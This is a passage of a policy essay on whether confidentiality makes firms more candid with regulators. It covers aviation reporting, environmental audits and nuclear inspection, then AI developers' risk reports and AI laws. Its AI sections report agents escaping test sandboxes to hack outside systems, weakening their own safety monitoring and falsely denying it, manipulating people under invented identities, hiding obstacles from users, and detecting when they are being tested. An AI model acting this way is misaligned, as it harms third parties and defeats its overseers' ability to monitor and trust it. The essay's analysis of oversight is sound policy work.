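People drew different lessons from the near-miss program too. The chairman of NASA's advisory subcommittee cited its collapse as evidence that reporters needed immunity. The FAA had concluded from its experience with near-miss reporting that people's willingness to report depended heavily on anonymity. Both may be right, because people have more reason to hide their names once they can be punished.

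In 1979, FAA administrator Langhorne Bond proposed ending the immunity while keeping reporters anonymous. The FAA still could not have used a NASA report against a pilot, but it could have punished a violation it learned about elsewhere. This would have been close to an ideal test of whether anonymity was enough without immunity. After protests from pilots, controllers and members of Congress, the FAA settled for narrowing the immunity. One report had previously protected everybody involved in an incident, but now it protected only the person who filed it, and only if they had filed within ten days and had no earlier violation on their record.

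*The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997) describes a rise from about 3,000 reports a year to 32,000. The program therefore survived the narrowing of immunity that its defenders had feared would destroy it. But the new rule gave a pilot and copilot reason to file separate reports about the same mistake, as Eisenbraun predicted. Some of the increase may come from these duplicate reports, and some from more flights and wider awareness of the program.

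Only about 3% of the early reports concerned matters that might lead to FAA enforcement, so immunity is unlikely to explain most of the reporting. But pilots can't always tell whether they have broken a rule, and some did file as a precaution. Bond described an airline that gave its pilots blank forms and told them to send one in whenever they might have come close to a violation.

Immunity had a drawback, because it kept the FAA from penalizing some pilots. The FAA completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, and Bond said immunity had prevented another 116. Congressman John Burton, who chaired the hearing, replied that about 28% of those had failed because the FAA had not asked NASA in time whether a report existed. Even if Burton was right, immunity may have prevented more than 80 actions, about a quarter as many as the FAA completed.

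The candor of the reports is harder to judge. A NASA official testified that 70% of them contained information about human error, and that people often admitted mistakes to NASA that they wouldn't admit to anyone else. But the FAA's regional directors all told Bond that the program had provided no significant information they didn't already have. Both agencies had a stake in the answer, and as late as 2004 neither had a formal national evaluation of the program, according to a GAO report quoted in *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up?* (Toffel and Short, 2007).

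The program's secrecy also differs from the kind the candor argument recommends. NASA published studies and safety bulletins based on the reports, so outsiders could learn what had gone wrong. But under the current rules, as the FAA describes them, the FAA may not ask NASA who was involved, and NASA may not tell it. A confidential filing instead tells the regulator who is reporting and keeps the contents from the public. Aviation's experience therefore shows more about fear of the regulator than about fear of the public.

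### Secret audits and forgiven violations

In the 1990s, many US states passed laws to encourage companies to audit their own compliance with environmental law. Privilege laws typically let a company keep an audit from the public and regulators, and prevented anyone from using it as evidence. Immunity laws generally waived fines for violations that a company found in an audit and disclosed. *Environmental Audit Privilege Laws* (1996) lists 14 states that had privilege laws by August 1995, six of which also granted immunity.

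The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) opposed these laws. In December 1995, it offered companies its own deal, the Audit Policy. If a company promptly disclosed and corrected a violation it had found itself, the EPA would waive the punitive part of the fine. The company still had to pay back whatever it had saved by breaking the rule. The EPA did not offer to keep the disclosure secret.

Stafford (2007), in *Should You Turn Yourself In?*, used differences among states to estimate how privilege laws and immunity laws each affected the chance that a facility would disclose a violation, controlling for its size, inspection history and record of violations. The study covered about 631,000 facilities regulated under hazardous waste law, of which only 325 disclosed a violation to the EPA in 2001.

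A typical facility had about a 0.02% chance of disclosing a violation in a year. An immunity law roughly doubled that chance. A privilege law had no statistically significant effect, and Stafford's estimate was slightly below zero. Stafford's explanation is that privilege makes an audit less risky but gives the company no direct reason to disclose what the audit found.

This is probably the best available comparison of secrecy with immunity, but it doesn't rule out a modest effect of secrecy. Judging by the margin of error, a privilege law could have increased disclosure by up to about half the estimated effect of an immunity law. Among the roughly 35,000 facilities that produced the most waste, even the effect of immunity wasn't statistically significant. That may be mainly because the sample was smaller, since the estimate was only somewhat lower than for all facilities.

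States also did not choose their laws at random, and those that passed immunity laws may have had friendlier relations with industry or promoted self-audits more actively. Stafford used the EPA's list of disclosures, so the study probably missed companies that reported violations only to a state agency. If privilege laws mainly encouraged those reports, the study would have understated the laws' effect.

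A 1998 survey by the National Conference of State Legislatures found no benefit from either privilege or immunity laws. *National Conference of State Legislatures Study Finds That State Environmental Audit Laws* (Stoner and Miller, 1999) describes the survey, in which interviewers questioned environmental managers at 988 factories. Among factories that conducted audits, 28% had disclosed a violation in states with a privilege or immunity law, compared with 29% in states with neither. Stoner and Miller worked for the EPA, which had paid for the survey and opposed the laws, but did not write the questions.

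The survey was not very sensitive, because it grouped privilege and immunity laws together and asked whether a factory had *ever* disclosed a violation found in an audit. The answer would be the same for a factory that disclosed a violation before its state passed a law and one that disclosed because of the law. Only 41% of the factories approached took part, and managers with something to hide may have been more likely to refuse.

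The threat of inspection seems to matter more. Stafford found that facilities with more inspections in the previous five years were more likely to disclose. *Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) found that recent inspections, prosecutions and targeted enforcement campaigns also made disclosure more likely. In 1996, for example, the EPA wrote to 22 small steel mills in the Midwest, offering reduced penalties for violations they disclosed and warning that inspections would begin the next year. Twelve of the mills disclosed violations. The EPA got these disclosures without promising secrecy, though there was no comparison group and the letters combined a threat with a reward.

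None of this directly refutes the candor argument, because a typical privilege law hid the audit from both the regulator and the public. The law made it safer for a company to audit itself, but in much the same way it also made it safer to stay silent. A better test would be a law that required companies to give their audits to the regulator but kept those audits secret from everyone else.

### What were the companies admitting?

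Stafford cites earlier research showing that more than 90% of the violations companies disclosed under the Audit Policy concerned reporting and recordkeeping. Such violations can matter, since a missing record may hide a dangerous release, but the typical disclosed violation was minor compared with those inspectors found themselves.

Companies may have had a good reason to disclose minor violations. Stafford estimated that a typical facility had a 1.87% chance of inspection the following year if it disclosed nothing and 0.04% if it disclosed a violation. For a typical facility with a poor record, the chance fell from about 15% to 0.1%. A company could therefore admit to filing a form late and reduce its chance of an inspection that might uncover something worse. Stafford shows that this strategy could work, but not how many companies used it.

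Toffel and Short found that facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act had better compliance records after disclosing violations, which is some evidence that they disclosed in good faith. Regulators also inspected these facilities less, especially those that already had good records. Stafford had found the largest reduction in inspections among hazardous waste facilities with poor records, so regulators may respond differently in the two programs.

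Better records are encouraging, because a company that only wanted to distract inspectors would have less reason to fix its other problems. But Toffel and Short note that a company may disclose violations to win inspectors' goodwill, and that inspectors might then cite it for fewer violations. In the official record, this leniency would look the same as better behavior.

### Governments' tips to nuclear inspectors

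The clearest evidence that confidentiality by itself can increase reporting comes from international nuclear inspection. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks whether countries are secretly developing nuclear weapons. Other governments sometimes detect a hidden facility first, through spies or satellites, but may hesitate to reveal what they know.

Carnegie and Carson explain this reluctance in *Secrets in Global Governance*. If a government reveals an intercepted telephone call, the people it was listening to can change how they communicate. If it reveals what an informant told it, the informant may be imprisoned or killed. In 1978, for example, the United States had clear indications that Pakistan had misled it about a secret nuclear weapons program. US officials recognized that publicity would help other countries put pressure on Pakistan, but they kept the information to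 themselves.

If an agency can protect such information, governments can instead show it the evidence and let inspectors act on it without revealing the source to the country under suspicion. Carnegie and Carson (2019), in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, tested this with new data on intelligence disclosures to the IAEA and an analysis of every case of nuclear proliferation. They found that governments shared more intelligence after the IAEA strengthened its protections, and that the number of suspected nuclear facilities then fell.

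Confidentiality is easier to separate from other protections here than in aviation, because a government that passes on a tip about another country isn't confessing to anything and so doesn't need immunity. But other influences may have changed at the same time. An agency is likely to improve its security when governments are especially worried about secret weapons programs, and that worry would also make them more willing to share what they know.

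Informing on someone else is also very different from admitting one's own fault. Governments wanted to protect their sources and methods, so the finding supports the trade secrecy and security arguments for confidentiality more than the candor argument.

Protection also didn't make governments tell the IAEA everything. Carnegie and Carson point out that a government can still choose which secrets to share according to its own interests, and so subtly influence whom the agency investigates. It could report a rival's hidden facility and say nothing about an ally's. The agency would then have more accurate information than before, but possibly a more distorted picture of which countries were breaking the rules.

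### Telling honesty from volume

The Princeton experiment, in which students sent private or public messages, isolated the effect of the audience better than any of these field studies, because the researchers knew the truth and could see when a sender lied. To do the same with real firms, researchers would have to find out what each firm knew and compare it with what the firm reported.

In *Privilege by Design*, Hester (2022) proposes using experiments to decide how much protection environmental audits should get, after decades of stalemate between supporters and opponents. One possible design would randomly assign firms to receive confidentiality, immunity, both, or neither. Inspectors would then check a random sample of firms from every group for serious problems that the firm had already found, without knowing what each firm had reported.

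The main result would be the share of those known problems that firms had disclosed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that inspectors find evidence of 30 serious known problems in each group. The group whose reports are public filed 40 reports, which covered 12 of its problems, and the group whose reports are confidential filed 90, which also covered 12. Confidentiality would have more than doubled the number of reports without making firms more candid about serious problems. If the 90 reports had covered 24 of the problems, confidentiality would have doubled the share that firms disclosed.

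The random inspections would be essential because, under the Audit Policy, facilities that disclosed something became less likely to be inspected. Researchers who relied on ordinary inspection records might wrongly conclude that those facilities had less to hide. Firms would also have to believe the promises they received. The FAA's experience in 1975 suggests that a promise may have little effect if people distrust the agency making it.

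Even this design would miss problems that a firm avoided investigating, or found but never wrote down. Researchers could partly allow for this by counting each firm's audits.

Aviation offers a cheaper way to check, because radar and flight recorders may capture an incident even if nobody reports it. Researchers could compare those recordings with pilots' reports to NASA to see which mistakes the pilots left out. But the protection that makes pilots willing to report also makes this comparison difficult. Bond complained that the FAA couldn't verify the program's reports because it didn't know who had made them. NASA itself would have to match each report with the recordings in the few days before it removed the pilot's name.

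## What have AI developers told outsiders in public and in confidence?

In 2026, Anthropic gave an outside evaluator a fuller report on its models' risks than it gave the public, and the extra material made its safeguards look weaker. This fits the candor argument, but AI developers also published a lot of damaging news that year. Where they were slow to report an incident, a promise of secrecy probably would not have helped much.

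### What METR read in private

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assessed the danger of catastrophe from misalignment (models acting on aims their developer didn't intend), automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic removed some passages from the public version, but METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, read the internal one.

In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave their best guess that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk.

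The withheld passages included examples relevant to monitoring, the systems Anthropic uses to watch what its models do. After reading them, METR thought the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The examples didn't change METR's overall conclusion, which was based on what the models couldn't do. They would matter more for a later model capable of serious harm, because Anthropic would then depend on its monitoring to catch that harm.

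Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic withheld the examples because they were embarrassing. In its earlier report on the Mythos Preview model, Anthropic said it redacted text that might help people misuse the models or might reveal commercially sensitive information without enough benefit to the public. A description of a gap in monitoring could fall under the first reason, since somebody might exploit the gap, but it would also embarrass a company that markets itself as careful.

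Anthropic also said in its public report that AI was making its own research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

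Both versions could be true, like the long and short reports about the logging tool. The public version left out how close the estimate was to the threshold and how unsure the company was of the estimate. It also left out the reason to think the estimate was too high, which favored Anthropic. The private version was therefore more informative, but not all of the added detail was damaging.

METR reached a less reassuring conclusion than Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

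### Why secrecy can't take the credit

Anthropic was franker in the private report than in the public one, but secrecy may not be the reason. The company may have written the examples about monitoring for its own managers, who need to know where the gaps are, and then removed them before publication. If so, it would have written the same internal report even with no outside reader. Showing that secrecy made Anthropic franker would require knowing what it would have written if it had expected to publish every word.

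METR also has much less power than a regulator. It can't fine Anthropic or hold up a release, so the company, unlike the weak banks in Berlin's model, risked little by being open with it. Anthropic's openness shows that a developer will share bad news with a reader who can't punish it, but doesn't show that it would tell a state agency the same thing.

The evaluators also could not tell what was missing from both versions. For the misalignment review, they worked only from the internal report and described their effort as "relatively lightweight". If Anthropic had left a failure out of that report, the evaluators would have had little chance of noticing. By contrast, Turner and colleagues could find missing antidepressant trials because the FDA had a list of the trials from the start.

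There is also a selection problem, because Anthropic agreed to the review and could veto its publication or redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues report that they changed none of their conclusions during the company's check. That speaks well of Anthropic in this case, but a developer that expected a worse review might not have invited one, and the public might never learn of a review that a developer had vetoed.

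For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of misalignment risks from the AI agents they use internally. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, no additional redacted information was important to its conclusions. Withheld evidence therefore apparently mattered less to METR's conclusions about these four companies in the spring than it did in the summer, when it changed METR's view of one company's monitoring. The two exercises asked different questions, so we can't treat this difference as a trend.

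### Private access with public conclusions

METR's arrangement differs from a confidential filing because METR publishes its conclusions, which can improve the public record even when the evidence stays private. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 report on automated research, METR (2026) found that the company had counted one missing survey answer as negative. It also objected that the survey was too small and coarse to reveal much about the overall risk. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had relied on Anthropic's report alone.

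An official who spotted the same error in a confidential filing could have asked the company to correct it, but outsiders would not have learned that the original argument was weak.

How much outsiders learn depends on the redactions. According to Brinsa, Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training data and time with its researchers from August 12 to October 29, 2026. Most of the METR team judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

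METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's evaluators found most informative. Anthropic told them it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR wrote that readers would have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

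This is a trade secrecy argument, and it may well be right. If a redacted chart shows how to train models faster, publishing it could speed up the race that many people at these companies say they want to slow. But readers are in much the same position as if Anthropic had been hiding something embarrassing. They get the conclusion and a wide range of uncertainty, and can't judge whether METR weighed the evidence sensibly. METR did have the right to reveal that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Someone reading a bank's annual report would not learn the equivalent about the bank's examination.

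METR's report on the breach of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data, was easier to check. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that a careful reader of the report can interpret the incident about as well as she can. She argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, partly so that outsiders can evaluate the evaluators. If evaluators gave only verdicts, a company could hire a friendly evaluator and nobody would know.

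Cotra also says that sharing details privately with a competitor is difficult socially and legally, so developers mostly learn about each other's safety work from publications. This seems to conflict with the Frontier Model Forum's account of candid private exchange among its members. Both could be true if members share some kinds of information easily, such as newly discovered vulnerabilities, and others hardly at all.

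In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and cited bank supervisors as a precedent. Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that Anthropic gave METR such access the next month.

The comparison with banks makes the arrangement look stronger than it is. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research center that hosts some of them. Anthropic could also decline METR's individual requests during the autumn assessment, whereas bank examiners can compel answers.

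Gyges's worry is essentially about capture, which is reasonable given the close relationship. METR's published reviews are some evidence against capture, since a captured evaluator would be unlikely to call the developer's main safety report far from adequate. But METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion each time, and outsiders who can't see the evidence can't tell whether it was right to agree.

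### An incident that Anthropic didn't know about

One of the clearest benefits of outside access had little to do with frankness. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Claude had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected to the internet.

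Anthropic had found these incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of its tests, but the scan missed some transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company found the missing ones in August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, and they revealed a fourth incident, which had happened in January. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found no other case as serious.

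The candor argument assumes that a firm knows its bad news and hesitates to share it. Here the firm had the record for about seven months without knowing what was in it, so a promise of confidentiality could not have brought the January incident to light any sooner. A request for the transcripts brought it to light. A regulator may therefore learn more about such incidents by asking for raw records than by making it safer for firms to summarize them.

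### Bad news that developers published

In 2026, companies put seriously damaging facts in public documents, contrary to a strong version of the candor argument, which holds that they will not.

By October 16, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Four days later it described two more recent cases, in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, and one agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI suggested a fairly benign cause but admitted that it had no satisfying explanation, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). A company that cared only about its image probably would not have volunteered that admission.

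System cards contain unflattering results too. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and reported that it took fewer improper actions than its predecessor in simulated workplace tasks, but that in two tests it more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked its work, such as a missing file. The system card also disclosed that the model showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested. That admission is especially damaging because a model that detects a test may behave better during it, which makes OpenAI's favorable results less convincing.

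Anthropic's public *Risk Report* also contained more bad news than most of the coverage suggested. Journalists led with the company raising its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* drew attention to a passage much deeper in the document. For 11 months, from May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers meant to stop Claude from helping anyone build a biological weapon had not been running on contractors' conversations. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) discusses further sections on agents that had run without monitoring or restrictions with access to sensitive resources, and on training that had directly rewarded misaligned behavior.

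A fact that appears late in a long report may not reach many people, like a failed trial described deep in an FDA review. That probably makes it easier to admit.

These disclosures don't show that developers publish everything important, because outsiders can't count the incidents developers kept private. System cards also describe models that a company has decided to release, and, as with the approved antidepressants, a developer may admit a flaw more readily when it believes the product is good enough to sell. Anthropic's public report left out examples that METR considered important. The evidence supports the claim that publicity makes companies leave some things out, but not the stronger claim that it keeps them from admitting anything serious.

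### When somebody else speaks first

Developers made some admissions only after another organization had gone public. On August 4, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 model had gone beyond the limits of a cybersecurity test. Agents had used invented human identities to manipulate people. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirmed that unsanctioned actions of this kind had affected real people and organizations in nine of the institute's 43 test runs.

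The institute also had bad news to report about itself. It had deliberately given the model internet access, which was its standard practice at the time, but it has since stopped doing so.

AISI had the most to lose if publishing such a result made developers stop cooperating, because they work with it voluntarily. Anthropic evidently kept cooperating. On October 23 it published its own analysis, alongside an independent report on the institute's website. One company's reaction over less than three months is weak evidence. But if publicity harmed cooperation as much as the D.C. Circuit assumed in the INPO case, Anthropic would probably have visibly withdrawn.

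Publishing the facts also let outsiders dispute a developer's interpretation of them. Anthropic wrote to Congress that the incidents in which Claude broke into outside systems were best understood as resulting from the misconfiguration, not as evidence of "misaligned goals". It later retreated from this claim. Nathan Calvin included the letter in a list of criticisms, which *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces, and Amodei conceded that the company could have handled it better. The letter may have drawn criticism mainly because people could compare it with what Anthropic had published about the incidents. If Anthropic had given that account only to an agency, the agency's officials would have had to notice the problem themselves.

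### Late reports that secrecy would not obviously have fixed

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. The Australian government was not told until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

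If OpenAI knew about the breach in June, it could have told a government official privately. It may have feared how the government would react, but then keeping the report from the public would have done little to help. Or it may not have known about the breach, as Anthropic didn't know about its January incident. A promise of secrecy wouldn't fix that problem, but better monitoring would, and a deadline for telling victims might.

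A similar delay followed an incident on an old German-language wiki, which OpenAI agents took over and used as a message board while working together on tasks. In late May, the agents began posting under the name of one of the site's administrators. The public heard about it in early September, but Moody (2026) writes in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue," But Recent Developments Lead Increasingly-Concerned Researchers* that OpenAI seems to have known many months earlier. This case fits the candor argument better than the Medicare breach because the company apparently had the information and kept quiet in public. It would be stronger evidence if OpenAI had told an official in confidence during those months, but nothing in Moody's account suggests that it did.

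The Hugging Face breach raised the question of whether a developer had to report such an incident. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could carry out cyberattacks, and had confined them to an isolated computing environment. According to Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, the agents exploited a previously unknown software flaw, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems to get the answers to the test. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an autonomous agent had attacked it. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that the agent was its own.

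Arnold and Llerena, who wrote the analysis for the Institute for Law and AI, conclude that state law arguably did not require OpenAI to disclose any of this. California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in identical terms. Three of the four categories require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The remaining one is the deception category, and each of its conditions leaves room for argument:

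- **Deception:** The agents bypassed OpenAI's restrictions, but they may simply have used every available means of finishing the task. Public accounts didn't reveal whether they tried to hide what they were doing.
- **The test exception:** OpenAI was testing for hacking ability, and apparently did not plan for an attack on a real company, so the exception for behavior that a test was designed to elicit probably doesn't apply.
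- **Increased catastrophic risk:** This is the hardest part to satisfy, because nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited.

As Arnold and Llerena point out, an agency often can't know whether an incident meets these conditions until it has investigated. The purpose of the report is to give the agency something to investigate. Even a mandatory report would have had to include little more than a date and a short summary. It would not have had to explain how secure the test environment was, how quickly OpenAI noticed the breach or whether the company had seen similar behavior before.

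The case is therefore a poor example of a firm that needed confidentiality to disclose an incident. OpenAI voluntarily published a summary, but the victim had already announced the attack, and OpenAI may have expected investigators to identify its agents anyway. Arnold and Llerena want confidentiality for intellectual property, and suggest letting companies combine and anonymize some reports so that nobody is punished for looking for problems. But they also credit the public discussion with much of what people learned in the first days after the breach. Many of the best questions came from academics, online skeptics and employees of rival companies, who could not have read a confidential report.

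### Subpoenas, lawsuits and what companies publish

Public candor does have a downside for developers. Arnold and Llerena warn that as long as reporting is voluntary, companies that offer information will face more scrutiny than companies that don't. The Hugging Face breach led to a US Senate hearing on September 30, titled "Rogue AI", where METR's president testified (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). A developer that had kept a similar incident quiet would have avoided that attention.

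Legal pressure grew in the autumn. In mid-October, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation it began that summer. CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. On October 14, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, as Florida had in June. They alleged that the company had presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026).

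According to the candor argument, these are the audiences that developers fear. Yet the companies did not visibly stop publishing bad news. OpenAI's account of agents weakening its monitoring, Anthropic's analysis of the AISI incident and the GPT-6.2 Astra system card all appeared after the eight states had sued and the FTC had confirmed its subpoenas.

The pressure may still have had an effect. The probe and the Florida suit had both begun by the summer, so the companies may already have become more careful by October. Lawyers may also have removed passages that no outsider will ever see. Some of these documents must have been in preparation for weeks.

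The legal threat can also encourage disclosure. The states accuse OpenAI of making its product sound safer than it was. A company facing that accusation has a reason to publish unfavorable test results, since they help show that it warned its customers. But the same results could help a plaintiff prove that the company knew about a danger and sold the product anyway. Which risk most worries a company's lawyers probably depends on whether the company has fixed the problem.

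Leaving a fact out of a system card gives a developer little protection, because the FTC can still subpoena its internal documents. The surest protection is not to write the fact down at all. If litigation makes developers less candid, they may therefore start by leaving facts out of their internal records, which would weaken a confidential filing based on those records as much as a public one.

Investors are also becoming a more important audience. By late October, Anthropic had filed a registration statement with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the document a company needs before it can sell shares to the public. Investors can sue over serious omissions from it. A stock market listing might therefore make Anthropic more forthcoming about events that matter to its finances, as listing seems to do for drug companies. It would do less to encourage disclosure of a failed safety test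 that had no obvious effect on revenue.

Researchers could test some of this with public documents. They could count the unfavorable results in system cards from before and after the summer of 2026, and compare companies under investigation with companies that aren't. Frequent releases would give them plenty of cards. But the FTC has said that people at other AI companies also received demands for testimony, so few developers may be left for comparison. Newer models may also behave better or worse than older ones. To separate a change in the models from a change in what companies admit, researchers would need some of the underlying test results, which the developers still control.

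## Do today's AI laws meet the conditions for candor?

Today's AI laws mostly do not meet the conditions for candor. The AI reporting laws of California, New York and Illinois keep filings from journalists and rivals, but they give officials little power to check a filing and set small fines for lying in one. The European Union's AI Act gives officials much stronger powers, but those officials have been able to fine developers of general-purpose models only since August 2, 2026.

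### What the laws keep secret, and from whom

The three state laws share most of their wording. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 but complained that it lacked "adequate specificity". The legislature then rewrote it to match California's SB 53 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Illinois's SB 315 uses much of the same text and adds annual audits by independent firms, which no state had required before, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

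| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential filings | Incident reports; summaries of risk from internal use | Same | Same | Safety frameworks, model reports and incident reports |
| Usual incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Secrecy rule | Exempt from state public-records law | Same | Same | Article 78 binds officials to confidentiality |
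| Explicit shield from subpoenas | None | None | None | None |
| Power to inspect | None in the act | None in the act | Private auditors only, from 2028 | Officials can demand documents and test models |
| Maximum fine for a false statement | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The state exemptions block public-records requests, but officials may still share filings. California officials can send incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, according to AGORA's copy of the law, *California SB 53* (2025). New York's office can share both incident reports and risk summaries, and must consider sending them to the state attorney general, under New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the bill that rewrote the RAISE Act. In Illinois, developers must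 send incident reports to both the attorney general and the emergency agency.

Attorneys general are among the outsiders that developers have most reason to fear, as the October lawsuits against OpenAI showed. In November 2026, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). These laws offer confidentiality but not immunity, so a developer that admits a failure in confidence may be admitting it to a future opponent in court.

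Sharing reports also weakens their secrecy. A report that New York's office sends to another government body stays exempt from New York's records law, but that law doesn't bind Texas or a federal agency. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange confidential AI reports over an existing platform for financial regulators. This could help a state with few experts, but each new recipient is another place a report could leak from, as banks learned when hackers got into the OCC's email.

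Two apparent drafting errors make the promises less certain. New York's exemption covers assessments of internal risk under section 1421, but the duty to send summaries of them is in section 1422. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) exempts employee reports made under section 30, but its whistleblower rules are in section 20. Courts will probably read both exemptions as the legislatures meant them, but a company lawyer deciding how much to put in writing may be less confident of that.

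The EU's promise of confidentiality also has limits. Article 78 requires officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential information, but a separate EU law covers public access to EU documents. The EU's highest court has refused to presume that drug companies' clinical reports are confidential, and nobody seems to have tested how it would treat a report on an AI model.

### Can officials check what they receive?

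The state agencies will know roughly what developers choose to tell them. A developer has to send only a summary of its internal risk assessment. The laws require a summary of "any" assessment, so a developer that assesses less also has less to report, though it could be fined for ignoring the assessment procedures in its own published framework.

New York's office could improve on this by writing rules that require further information, and the act specifically mentions information about what happens after an incident. But the office had barely any staff in 2026. Governor Hochul announced its first full-time hire that September (Spangler 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*), little more than three months before the law was due to take effect.

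Illinois will instead rely on private auditors, starting in 2028. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification. The auditor gets to see unredacted documents, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. These are real improvements, but the arrangement has several gaps:

- The developer chooses the auditor and pays it, so an auditor that is too critical may lose the next year's work.
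- The audit covers the section of the law on safety frameworks and public statements. The duty to report incidents is in another section.
- The developer can make auditors work on its premises and forbid them to take notes.
- The state receives only a redacted copy of the audit report, so the auditor may know more than the regulator.

In Illinois, the reader with the best access will therefore be a private firm that can't order the developer to do anything.

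The EU comes much closer to meeting the detection condition. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from a developer, ask for access to source code, and test a model or appoint outside experts to test it. It can also require the developer to fix, restrict or withdraw the model. Developers that sign the code of practice send the AI Office full reports on their riskiest models, but they must publish summaries only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. With so much kept confidential, outsiders will find it hard to tell how often officials use their power to check models.

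### The price of a false statement

The maximum fine for a first false statement is less than one day's revenue for the smallest company that these states count as a "large" developer. Such a company takes in $500 million a year, or about $1.4 million a day.

In Berlin's model, if the state catches one lie in ten, a $1 million fine gives the company enough reason to confess only if confessing would cost it less than about $110,000. If the state caught 60% of lies, that limit would rise to $1.5 million. Both amounts are small compared with the cost of delaying a major AI model. For a company with €10 billion in revenue, the EU's maximum fine is €300 million, which would be enough for confessions costing up to about €33 million even if officials caught only one lie in ten.

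This understates the risk of lying in the American states. A developer could be penalized for several violations, attorneys general can investigate and sue under other laws, and a public lawsuit over a false safety report would embarrass any company that markets itself as careful. But smaller frontier developers face no listed fine for a false safety statement, even though the three laws forbid them to make one.

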